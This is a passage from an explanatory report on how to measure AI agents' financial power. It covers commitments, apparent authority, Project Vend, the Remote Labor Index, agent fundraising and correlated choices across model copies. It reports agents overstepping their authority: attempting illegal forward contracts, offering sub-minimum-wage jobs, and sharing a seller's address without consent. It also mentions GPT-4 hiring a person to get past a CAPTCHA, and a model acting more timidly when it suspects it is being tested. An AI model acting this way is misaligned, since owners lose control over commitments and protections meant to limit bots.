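The change from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 more than doubled the result. To keep the newer model from building up more than the older one did, an owner would have had to give it less money or tighter rules. The last row shows that a newer model doesn't always do more with its money, at least on this task, so an owner can't work out the right adjustment from a version number. The overall trend is still upward. A straight line Andon Labs fitted to the record-setting models rises by $822 a month.

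A cap on an agent's starting money does little to limit its spending if it can reinvest what it earns, so a more efficient model can build up a much larger balance. A cap on monthly payments prevents most of that growth. If the two soda-buying agents could each spend only $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, the one paying $1.00 a can would get 6,000 cans a year and the one paying $1.40 would get about 4,285. The better buyer would still get 40 percent more for the same money, but its advantage wouldn't compound.

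Upgrades are easy to miss because the payment system usually doesn't record them. A company card keeps the same number, spending cap and list of merchants when someone changes the model behind the agent. A careful owner could have the card's limits expire whenever the model changes, then try the new model on a familiar task with a small budget before setting new limits. Fable's year with the vending machine is a reason not to rely entirely on such a trial, since a model that suspects it is being tested may spend more timidly than it would later.

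Limits on computing costs can become outdated even faster. GPT-6 Sol achieved 93 percent of Astra's result for about an eighth of the fees. A company that budgeted $810 to run one Astra agent for a simulated year could run seven Sol agents for the same money, each doing almost as well.

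## What financial power never shows up as a payment?

A company can track every payment its agent makes and still not know how much the agent has committed it to spend. Suppose an agent has a card with a $500 monthly limit and accepts a 12-month supply contract at $400 a month. After the first month, the payment log shows $400, but the contract commits the company to a total of $4,800. The contract creates an obligation, which is a binding promise to pay or deliver something later.

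The card limit doesn't cap how much the agent can commit the company to pay. If the agent signs ten contracts like this one, the card issuer will decline most of the monthly payments, but the company will still owe $48,000. The exposure formula covers only payments, so it would leave out nearly all of this debt. An agent may also be able to order on credit without a card, using only an email account and its company's reputation, because many suppliers ship goods first and expect payment 30 days later.

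### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent named Luna, in April 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* adds that Luna also has authority over supplier contracts.

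The lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. Andon Labs signed the lease, but an agent with permission to sign leases could have taken on the same obligation while paying no more than the first month's rent upfront.

Luna chose the shop's two full-time workers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the agent running an Andon Labs café posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. At $25 an hour, two full-time workers would cost $104,000 a year, more than Luna's budget, but no payment would appear in a log until the first payday. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, so it would have to pay them if the shop ran out of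 money.

In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists decisions it made without prior human approval, including orders for tinned seafood and consignment deals for art. Under a consignment deal, a shop displays an artist's work and pays the artist only when the work sells. Luna can fill a wall with art without making a payment, but the shop then owes the artist either money or the unsold work.

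An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. They also reviewed and carried out Luna's first firing of a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and recommended the firing only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy.

By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of that drop, so the $60,000 figure probably leaves out some of the rent, the wages or the fees for running the model. It also doesn't subtract the more than $200,000 in rent still to come.

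### Apparent authority

A company can be bound by a promise its agent makes, even if it had forbidden the agent to make it. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which is what the company has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what outsiders reasonably believe it has permitted because of the company's own conduct. A furniture store that puts a salesperson on the floor may have to honor a 10 percent discount she offers, even if her manager had privately told her not to give discounts.

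Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the distinction between actual and apparent authority to chatbots. A chatbot's scripts and instructions define its actual authority, while the company's branding and calling it customer service can create apparent authority. An owner's rules alone therefore don't determine how much an agent can commit the owner to.

An AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense because it isn't a legal person. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) therefore applies apparent authority only by analogy. In the firm's view, a company is more likely to be bound the more it presents its chatbot as an official way to do business. *Artificial acceptance*, from the British law firm Cripps, instead treats the AI as an instrument, so whoever deploys it is bound by the terms it accepts. *Delegating to Machines* notes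 that in the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognizes contracts formed by electronic agents even if no human knew about them. Nearly every state has adopted this act.

Apparent authority applies only when the customer's belief in the agent's authority is reasonable. Hinojosa recounts a Reddit post about a customer of a small British business who spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80 percent discount, then placed an order for more than £8,000. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa thinks businesses should generally stand behind their chatbots' promises, but finds this case easier to resolve because of how the customer behaved.

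### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page stating that they couldn't apply after traveling. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to grant the reduced fare.

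Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot had apparent authority or had made a contract. Air Canada raised contract terms only as a defense, which failed because the airline didn't produce them. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes the ruling more broadly, as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems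 say on their behalf.

The legal ground for a claim affects how much a company can owe for a chatbot's promise. In a contract claim, the customer can usually recover the value of what the company promised. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. The two amounts were about the same for Moffatt, who received the C$650.88 difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees. They could be very different if a chatbot agreed to sell a $60,000 truck for $1. An enforceable contract would be worth $59,999 to the buyer, but a buyer who had paid only the $1 might recover little more than $1 for misrepresentation.

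### Later cases

Later courts have disagreed about how far companies are liable for their chatbots. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible after their company's chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal. It applied a law against misleading commercial practices, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a chatbot can bind a company to a deal.

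*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese case in which a chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI can't make legally recognized expressions of intent, so the promise wasn't an offer from the company. That reasoning seems to protect any company from its chatbot's promises. But Liang was asking a general chatbot for information, and a company that deploys an agent specifically to quote prices would have a weaker case for ignoring its quotes.

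DLA Piper found no similar US decision as of June 2026. California's AB 316 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should go further and treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer is bound by its actions just as a company is bound by a contract its human agent signs.

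A dispute in North Carolina may test whether an AI assistant's promise can bind a landlord. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Laura Mack owed $4,000 in rent and received emails from her leasing office, written by an AI assistant, agreeing that she could pay on November 30. The landlord evicted her anyway, saying it hadn't known about the extension. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that the assistant could handle questions about rent, and such a statement can create apparent authority. Mack has asked a court to reverse the eviction. If the court holds the landlord to the extension, the assistant will have made a binding concession without spending anything.

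### Discounts, refunds and free tungsten

An agent that sets prices can also give away its owner's money by charging too little. Suppose a shop buys a drink for $2.40 and sells it for $3.00. A 25 percent discount turns a profit of 60 cents into a loss of 15 cents, but the payment log records only the $2.25 payment from the customer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes Claudius, an agent then running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes that it then priced below cost.

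Claudius also passed up profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. The shop's accounts would not show the $85 it might have made.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, Claudius got newer models, better tools and a supervisor, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. The shop then gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers, but granted about eight times as many. An owner who tracked only discounts would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

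Claudius could not make purchases itself in this phase and had to ask a human each time. A count of its outgoing payments would have been zero, even though it set prices for shops in San Francisco, New York and London.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the giveaway that was largest on paper. An agent running an office vending machine held a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him use the credit to pay the $1,000. The agent calculated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40. Its account held about $1,001. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders.

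These promises totaled nearly 500 times the agent's balance, but they probably created much less legal liability than that. The machines were in technology companies' offices, where people often tried to fool the agents, and few customers could reasonably believe that a vending machine would sell them a truck for a dollar. A more believable offer, such as 30 percent off office chairs, would cost the owner less to honor but would be harder to get out of legally.

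### The onion contract

During the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the price had gone up by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had gone down, the engineer would pay the shop.

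This is a forward contract, which fixes a price now for a later sale. If onions rose to $1 a pound, the shop would owe $140. If they rose to $2, it would owe $540, and the possible loss has no upper limit. The shop would pay nothing when it made the agreement, so a spending cap wouldn't stop it from making one.

Neither AI agent saw a problem until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Cash then called off the plan. Claudius also tried to hire an employee to guard the shop against thieves, offering $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius stopped when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

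### Directing other people's money

An agent's throughput is the amount of money whose destination it decides or approves, regardless of who owns the money. Suppose an agent approves invoices for a construction company. It handles 1,000 a month, averaging $3,000 each, so its throughput is $3 million a month. The agent has no wallet or card, and the payments leave the company's bank account under the company's name.

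Throughput can overstate the agent's power. If 950 of those invoices match an order and a delivery record, the company may pay them whatever the agent does. The agent's judgment then matters only for the other 50, worth $150,000. But if it can also add suppliers or change their bank details, it could send money almost anywhere. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to record both the total the agent approved and which payments it could have changed.

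One agent in Andon Labs' safety report told a staff member that the next step was for a cardholder to order a $299 Apple Watch. If a cardholder did so, a payment log would list that person as the buyer and wouldn't show that the agent had prompted the purchase.

An approver's power also depends on who else has to agree. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 48 and 3 percent of a company, and decisions need a majority. Any two of them can pass a decision but none can do it alone, so the smallest shareholder is as useful an ally as either of the others.

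The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each voter is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without them. Any two of the three shareholders can win together, and both members of each pair are decisive. When all three vote together, nobody is decisive, because the other two would still win. Each shareholder therefore has two of the six decisive votes, or a third of the voting power. If the company is worth $10 million, a $300,000 stake carries as much voting power as a $4.9 million stake. If the largest shareholder buys another 2 percent of the company from the second largest, it has 51 percent of the shares and all the voting power.

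An agent that votes the 3 percent stake on its owner's behalf would have a third of the voting power without owning any shares. It would also have a third of the power over payments if approval took any two of a manager, an accountant and the agent. If all three must agree, each still scores a third on the index, but the agent can now block any payment by itself and needs both colleagues to approve one.

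Control can be far more concentrated than wealth in the real economy too. In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston examined the ownership of 43,060 transnational corporations, including indirect control through chains of companies. For example, a firm that owns 51 percent of a second company, which owns 51 percent of a third, can control the third with an indirect stake of only about 26 percent.

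"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the total value of transnational corporations, and that a core group of 147 corporations held nearly 40 percent. The top-ranked shareholders had about ten times as much control as their wealth alone would suggest. These figures estimate potential control because they come from shareholdings, not observed votes. That fits a definition of power as a capacity, but some of these shareholders, such as fund managers with many small stakes, may rarely use their control.

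### Recording commitments when an agent makes them

Governments can track obligations before they become payments. In the US federal budget, Congress gives an agency budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. The agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract or places an order. An outlay occurs when the government pays, which may be years later for something like a ship. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has provided, so the limit applies as soon as they sign a contract.

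A company could treat its agent's budget the same way. Suppose the company lets the agent commit up to $6,000 over a year, and the agent signs the supply contract from the start of this section.

| Time | Committed | Paid so far | Still owed | Left to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | $4,800 | $0 | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| After 1 month | $4,800 | $400 | $4,400 | $1,200 |
| After 6 months | $4,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
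| After 12 months | $4,800 | $4,800 | $0 | $1,200 |

The agent couldn't sign a second contract of the same size because it has only $1,200 left to commit. Someone who checked only the payment log after the first month would think it had $5,600 left.

Recording the full amount of a contract that the company can cancel would overstate what it owes. For government leases with a cancellation clause, US budget rules generally require agencies to record the first year's rent plus the cost of canceling. A company could similarly record the payments due during the notice period plus any cancellation fee. The onion contract would be harder to record, since its cost depends on a future price. The company could record a pessimistic estimate, or refuse any contract that doesn't limit how much it can lose.

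A commitment ledger shows what an agent has promised, but its power also includes the promises it could make. The agent's unused authority, such as the $1,200 in the table, measures these only if the company can enforce the limit. An agent that can accept contracts by email may be able to exceed the limit, and apparent authority may still bind the company.

The ledger also wouldn't show everything an agent gives away. Store credits belong in the ledger because the shop owes its customers goods. Discounts don't create a debt, so the company would have to record the normal price next to the price charged. The missed sale of Irn-Bru would still go unrecorded. The company would also need a separate record of what the invoice agent approved, because the agent's decisions lead to payments the company may already owe.

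Even a complete record may not show who has to pay. As Wagman points out, no rule determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but goes against its user's instructions. The user, the model's provider, the merchant or the payment company could have to cover it.

An owner can't record a promise they don't know their agent has made. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Matt Robb, a tech reviewer, let Meta's Muse agent handle messages about a keyboard he was selling online. Muse accepted a lower offer and sent the buyer Robb's address without asking Robb. When the buyer drove to the building, Muse told him that Robb was home, but Robb was out and didn't know Muse had agreed to a sale.

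## What can an agent do with no money?

An agent with no money may still be able to earn some, ask for it, or do its work with free tools. Its balance doesn't measure these abilities. A balance is a stock, an amount at one moment, while earnings are a flow, an amount per day or month. Suppose two agents each have $0, but one can earn $100 a day translating documents. After 30 days, that agent can afford a $3,000 purchase, while the other still has $0.

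An agent with no money can still have access to the financial system. Denton thinks an AI system without that access couldn't act at a meaningful scale. The translating agent needs an account that can receive its fees, even if the account starts empty.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do work that people have paid freelancers to do. When it began, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects (Mazeika, 2025).

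The 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts their total value at $143,991, based on what the human work cost. That averages $600 a project, but half were worth $200 or less. In one project, the agent has to redesign a client's engagement ring around a different stone, and in another, make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

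The best score had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are much higher. The last two columns of the table multiply each success rate by the number of projects (240) and by their total value.

| Model | Success rate | Projects completed | Value at the average price |
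|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | $59,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | $31,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | $30,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | $26,000 |

The dollar figures are rough because they assume that the completed projects were worth as much on average as the others. If Fable 5.2's 99 successes were the 99 cheapest projects, they would be worth less than $20,000. That seems unlikely, because the Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested in mid-2026 did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and longer projects probably cost more.

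The agent also needs computing power, which someone has to pay for. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 use up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much on all 240 projects, it would spend $36,000, leaving about $23,000 of the $59,000. An agent that attempted one project a day would bring in an average of $248 a day and keep about $98. An agent with no money still couldn't start unless its owner or someone else paid for the first day's computing.

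These figures also depend on the work coming to the agent. The test leaves out projects that require dealing directly with a client, and agents don't have to find clients themselves. Agents have done badly at finding clients so far, both in MMM-Bench and in Bottleneck Labs' test. The index is therefore better evidence of what an agent could earn with a person or company bringing in the work than of what it could earn alone.

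An agent that completes only part of a job may earn nothing. Few clients would pay two-thirds of the price for a one-minute advertisement that stops after 40 seconds. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their organization's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65 percent. The same two models complete only about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, which has different tasks and gives no credit for work that a client would reject.

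Earning capacity is much harder to record than a balance. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it first adjusted to match human ratings of older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Some real clients wouldn't check either, so an agent might earn more than the quality of its work deserves.

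An agent can also lose its ability to earn without losing any money. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when evaluators had judged only 218 of its 240 projects. Until Anthropic restored access, an agent built on Fable 5 could have had thousands of dollars and been unable to do any work, unless its owner switched it to another model.

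### Raising money for charity

Agents have also raised money by asking for donations. In 2025, AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran four agents for about two hours a day over 30 days and had them raise money for a charity of their choice. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents picked Helen Keller International, which supplies vitamin A to children, and set up a donation page for it on JustGiving. They later added a second charity, Malaria Consortium.

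*Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, a campaign post from the final day, lists $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28 percent of the agents' $7,000 goal. The agents raised about $8 per agent per hour, probably less than they cost to run.

The agents depended heavily on people. AI Digest set up the project, called the AI Village, and streamed it to an audience. Moderators helped the agents, while some viewers distracted them with suggestions unrelated to the charities. The money counts toward the agents' throughput because they chose which charities would get it, but they couldn't spend it on anything else.

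The AI Village held another fundraiser for its first anniversary in 2026, this time for Doctors Without Borders. Twelve agents took part, according to *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, a post by one of them, gemini-3-1-pro. The campaign page, *AI Village Turns 1* by Claude Opus 46 Model, shows $505 raised toward a goal of $5,000. This fundraiser had three times as many agents as the earlier one, running on newer models, but raised about a quarter as much.

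A new rule may explain part of the drop. The human administrators had banned unsolicited outreach to people, according to gemini-3-1-pro in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. The novelty of AI fundraisers may also have worn off, and the agents had aimed too low. For weeks they celebrated beating the previous year's total, which they believed was $232, until a person told them it was nearly $2,000 (according to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*). We can't separate these causes, but a ban on contacting strangers would plausibly hurt a fundraiser more than having no money would.

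### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, attracted far more money. The researcher Andy Ayrey created it, and its strange, often funny posts gained a large following. On July 9, 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

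That October, the account endorsed GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because of a joke or trend). Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that GOAT's total market value rose to nearly $300 million and that Truth Terminal's wallet came to hold more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) acknowledge in *Truth Terminal* that an anonymous developer created the coin, which some accounts credited to the AI, but they still call the bot autonomous. Protos reports that Ayrey, who was in a better position to know, admitted it was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that the AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them, and that hundreds of people had spent months promoting their own coins to the account. People also supplied the first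 $50,000 and did all the buying.

Before the endorsement, Truth Terminal's wallet balance was a poor measure of what the account could do, because its most valuable asset was its audience. The $300 million figure overstates the account's influence, though, since most holders could never have sold at the latest price. Truth Terminal is also famous because it succeeded, so a fair estimate of what an AI account can raise would have to include all the accounts that asked for money and got nothing.

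### Free software and services

Many useful things cost an agent nothing. The AI Village's agents wrote their own scripts and published their campaign website with GitHub Pages, which hosts simple sites for free. The Center for AI Safety gives agents in the Remote Labor Index a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications, including four that are free for anyone to download: Blender for 3D models, GIMP for images, Audacity for sound and LibreOffice for documents.

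The budget formula doesn't limit how much an agent can use of a free good, so any limit has to come from something else, such as a cap on free accounts, a rule against automated users, or the agent's own skill. Two agents with $0 can therefore have very different options if one can install software and the other can't.

An agent can also get people's time for free. GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly asked people for help with its MMM-Bench businesses. If someone spends an hour setting up an account for an agent as a favor, that hour of skilled labor never appears in a payment log.

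### Things that aren't for sale

Other resources have no price because nobody may sell them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer called these forbidden trades "blocked exchanges". His list includes human beings, votes, court verdicts, political offices, and love and friendship. During the American Civil War, a drafted man could pay the government $300 to avoid serving. Walzer argues that a society should block this kind of trade, because it made a dangerous public duty fall on those who couldn't pay.

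Some of Walzer's examples, such as votes, are things people could buy, so the law has to forbid the sale. Others, such as friendship, need no such law, because paying someone to act like a friend doesn't make them one.

AI agents can have both kinds of resource. A company can give an agent a vote on which supplier to use, or permission to edit its website or read its personnel files, even if it wouldn't sell any of these to an outsider. Trust is more like friendship, since people usually give it to someone with a good record. For example, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many versions of Linux. The project eventually made Jia Tan a maintainer, with the power to publish new versions, and in 2024 two of those versions contained a hidden back door. An agent could build a record like that with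 very little money.

Money can still help an agent get these things indirectly. For example, a political campaign can't lawfully buy votes, but it can pay for advertisements that persuade people to vote for its candidate.

### Putting a price on access

Economists have a way to express the value of unpaid access in dollars. Let V be an agent's attainable utility for its goal, and let m be the money it has. The access is worth the sum s at which an agent without it would do equally well:

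V(m, access) = V(m + s, no access)

Economists call s the equivalent variation. Suppose an agent has 20 parcels to send, and a courier charges $10 for each. The owner has an account with the courier that lowers the price to $7. The agent needs $140 to send everything with the account and $200 without it, so for an agent with $140, access to the account is equivalent to having another $60.

The answer depends on how much money the agent has. In the table, V is simply the number of parcels sent.

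| Agent's money | Sent with the account | Sent without it | Value of the account (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $70 | 10 | 7 | $30 |
| $140 | 20 | 14 | $60 |
| $200 | 20 | 20 | $0 |

The discount doesn't help an agent with no money, because it can't pay even the discounted $7. It also doesn't help an agent with $200 whose only goal is to send the parcels. If that agent had a use for the cash left over, the account would be worth $60 to it. If the courier instead bills the owner directly, an agent with $0 can send all 20 parcels, so the account is worth $200 to it.

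The amount an agent would pay for access is a poor measure of the access's value when the agent has little money. An agent with $0 can't pay anything for the account that bills the owner, even though it would need $200 to do as well without the account.

The price of a paid alternative sets an upper limit on how much a free service is worth to an agent. If another company offers equally good web hosting for $5 a month, free hosting can't be worth more than $5 a month, since an agent with that much extra money could buy the alternative.

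The equation may have no solution when nobody will sell the access or a substitute for it. Suppose a hospital lets one agent change patients' appointments and wouldn't sell that permission at any price. If the goal is to move a particular appointment, an agent without the permission fails whether it has $100 or $100 million, so no value of s makes the two sides equal. This doesn't mean the permission is enormously powerful, since it might only let the agent move appointments.

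Whether s exists can depend on which methods we count. If a receptionist would move the appointment for a $500 bribe, then s is at most $500. A hospital would ignore bribes when working out what its agent may properly do, but it should count them if it wants to know what a hijacked agent could do.

Averaging over many goals can hide this problem. In the earlier example with one kind of good at $1 each, an agent with $10 had 11 options and an agent with $20 had 21. Suppose the first agent also learns a password that gives it access to ten outcomes that nobody sells, and it can choose any one of its 21 options. Both agents now have an empowerment of 4.39 bits, and the best option for each has an expected value of 0.955. By either measure, the password is worth $10. But if the first agent's actual goal is one of those ten outcomes, even $10 million can't replace the password.

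### Money an agent can't use

An agent's balance can also overstate its power. Some banks and retailers turn agents away, and identity checks can stop an agent even when a seller has no objection to AI. An agent with $50,000 in cryptocurrency might need an exchange to turn it into dollars, and the exchange may have to verify its customers' identities. Denton points out that most hiring and purchasing still depends on the regulated financial system, so an agent that fails such a check may be able to buy very little.

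Physical goods create another difficulty. An agent that orders a server needs an address to send it to and someone to unpack it and plug it in. Luna has shop workers who can do this, but an agent with only a wallet and a browser doesn't.

The same method can show how much a restricted agent's money is really worth. We look for the sum u that would let an unrestricted buyer do as well:

V(m, restricted) = V(u, unrestricted)

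Suppose an agent with $50,000 in stablecoins wants market data, but the sellers that accept its money have only $3,000 worth of data it can use. An unrestricted buyer could do as well with $3,000, so u is $3,000. The other $47,000 doesn't help the agent with this goal.

An agent may be able to pay someone to get around the restriction. Denton mentions that in 2023, GPT-4 hired a person through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. If someone bought the data for the agent and kept a tenth of the $50,000 as a fee, the agent would get $45,000 worth of data. The helper could also keep all the money. An AI agent can't sue, so it would have to rely on its owner to get the money back.

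## Whose money counts when many agents share one model?

A spending limit usually applies to one agent, but thousands or millions of agents may run on the same model. Although each has its own instructions, tools and funds, they share the habits and flaws the model acquired in training. An agent with a $100 limit on its card may therefore be one of many spending money in similar ways, and together they may spend far more.

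To measure that sum, we have to choose a unit of account, meaning whose money to add together.

| Unit of account | What we add up | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | The limit on its card or wallet | How much one hijacked copy could spend | Other copies working for the same owner |
| One customer's deployment | The limits of all the agents working for one owner | How much that owner could lose | Other customers' agents that make the same choices |
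| All copies of a model | The limits of every agent that runs on it | How much money a shared habit or flaw could move | Differences between customers' instructions |
| The company that runs the model | The limits of every agent using any of its models | How much money the company's decisions could influence | Differences between its models |

The last two totals would be hard for anyone to calculate. A model's provider knows how many copies are running, but may not know the limits on cards that customers got elsewhere. A card issuer knows the limits, but usually not which model is making the purchases.

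### A million copies with $100 each

Suppose a million copies of a model each have a $100 spending limit, so together they can direct $100 million. Each copy spends its $100 at one of two equally good sellers.

If every copy independently picks one of the two sellers at random, the sellers split the money almost equally. The number of copies that choose the first seller has a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) of √(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500. Those 500 copies control $50,000, or 0.05% of the total. If all the copies choose the same seller, it gets $100 million and the other gets nothing. A list of wallets would look the same in both cases, with a million small accounts and no powerful one.

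Most real cases probably fall in between. Let N be the number of copies and ρ the correlation between any two copies' choices, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The standard deviation of a seller's share is then

½ × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of a seller's share | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 percentage points | $50,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 percentage points | $500,000 |
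| 0.01 | 5 percentage points | $5 million |
| 0.16 | 20 percentage points | $20 million |
| 1 | 50 percentage points | $50 million |

Nobody comparing a handful of agents would notice a correlation of 0.0001, but with a million copies it makes the typical swing ten times as large. We would get a correlation of 0.16 if each copy picked the seller the model favors 70 percent of the time and we didn't know in advance which seller that was. That seller would then get about $70 million.

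The copies may gain nothing from this. No copy can redirect another's money, and the effect occurs even if no copy has information about the others. The power belongs to whoever can change which option the model favors, such as the model's provider or a seller who learns what influences its choices.

### Evidence that copies choose alike

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, tested shopping agents in a mock online store with eight listings in each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The team ran 1,000 trials per category with each model, shuffling the listings every time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch in 45 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25 percent. An even split would have given each watch 12.5 percent. The agents never chose some stapler brands.

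The store's layout and labels also affected what the agents chose. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The platform that awards the badge can therefore redirect a lot of spending without handling the money.

Sellers also had some influence. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents. The rewrite had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the tests, but in one it raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. If a million copies of GPT-4.1 each spent $100 and responded the same way, that one edit would redirect $21.8 million.

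*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a different shared habit in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Up to 100 customer agents ordered meals or hired contractors from as many as 300 business agents, and the team ran each experiment five times. Every model chose the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time. The paper puts the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors.

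These agents shared a rule of favoring whichever seller answered first, rather than a preference for a particular seller. The money still spreads out if different sellers answer first for different customers, but a seller that always answers fastest could get nearly all of it. Predicting where the money would go requires knowing both the agents' habits and the sellers' response times.

### Do newer models still agree?

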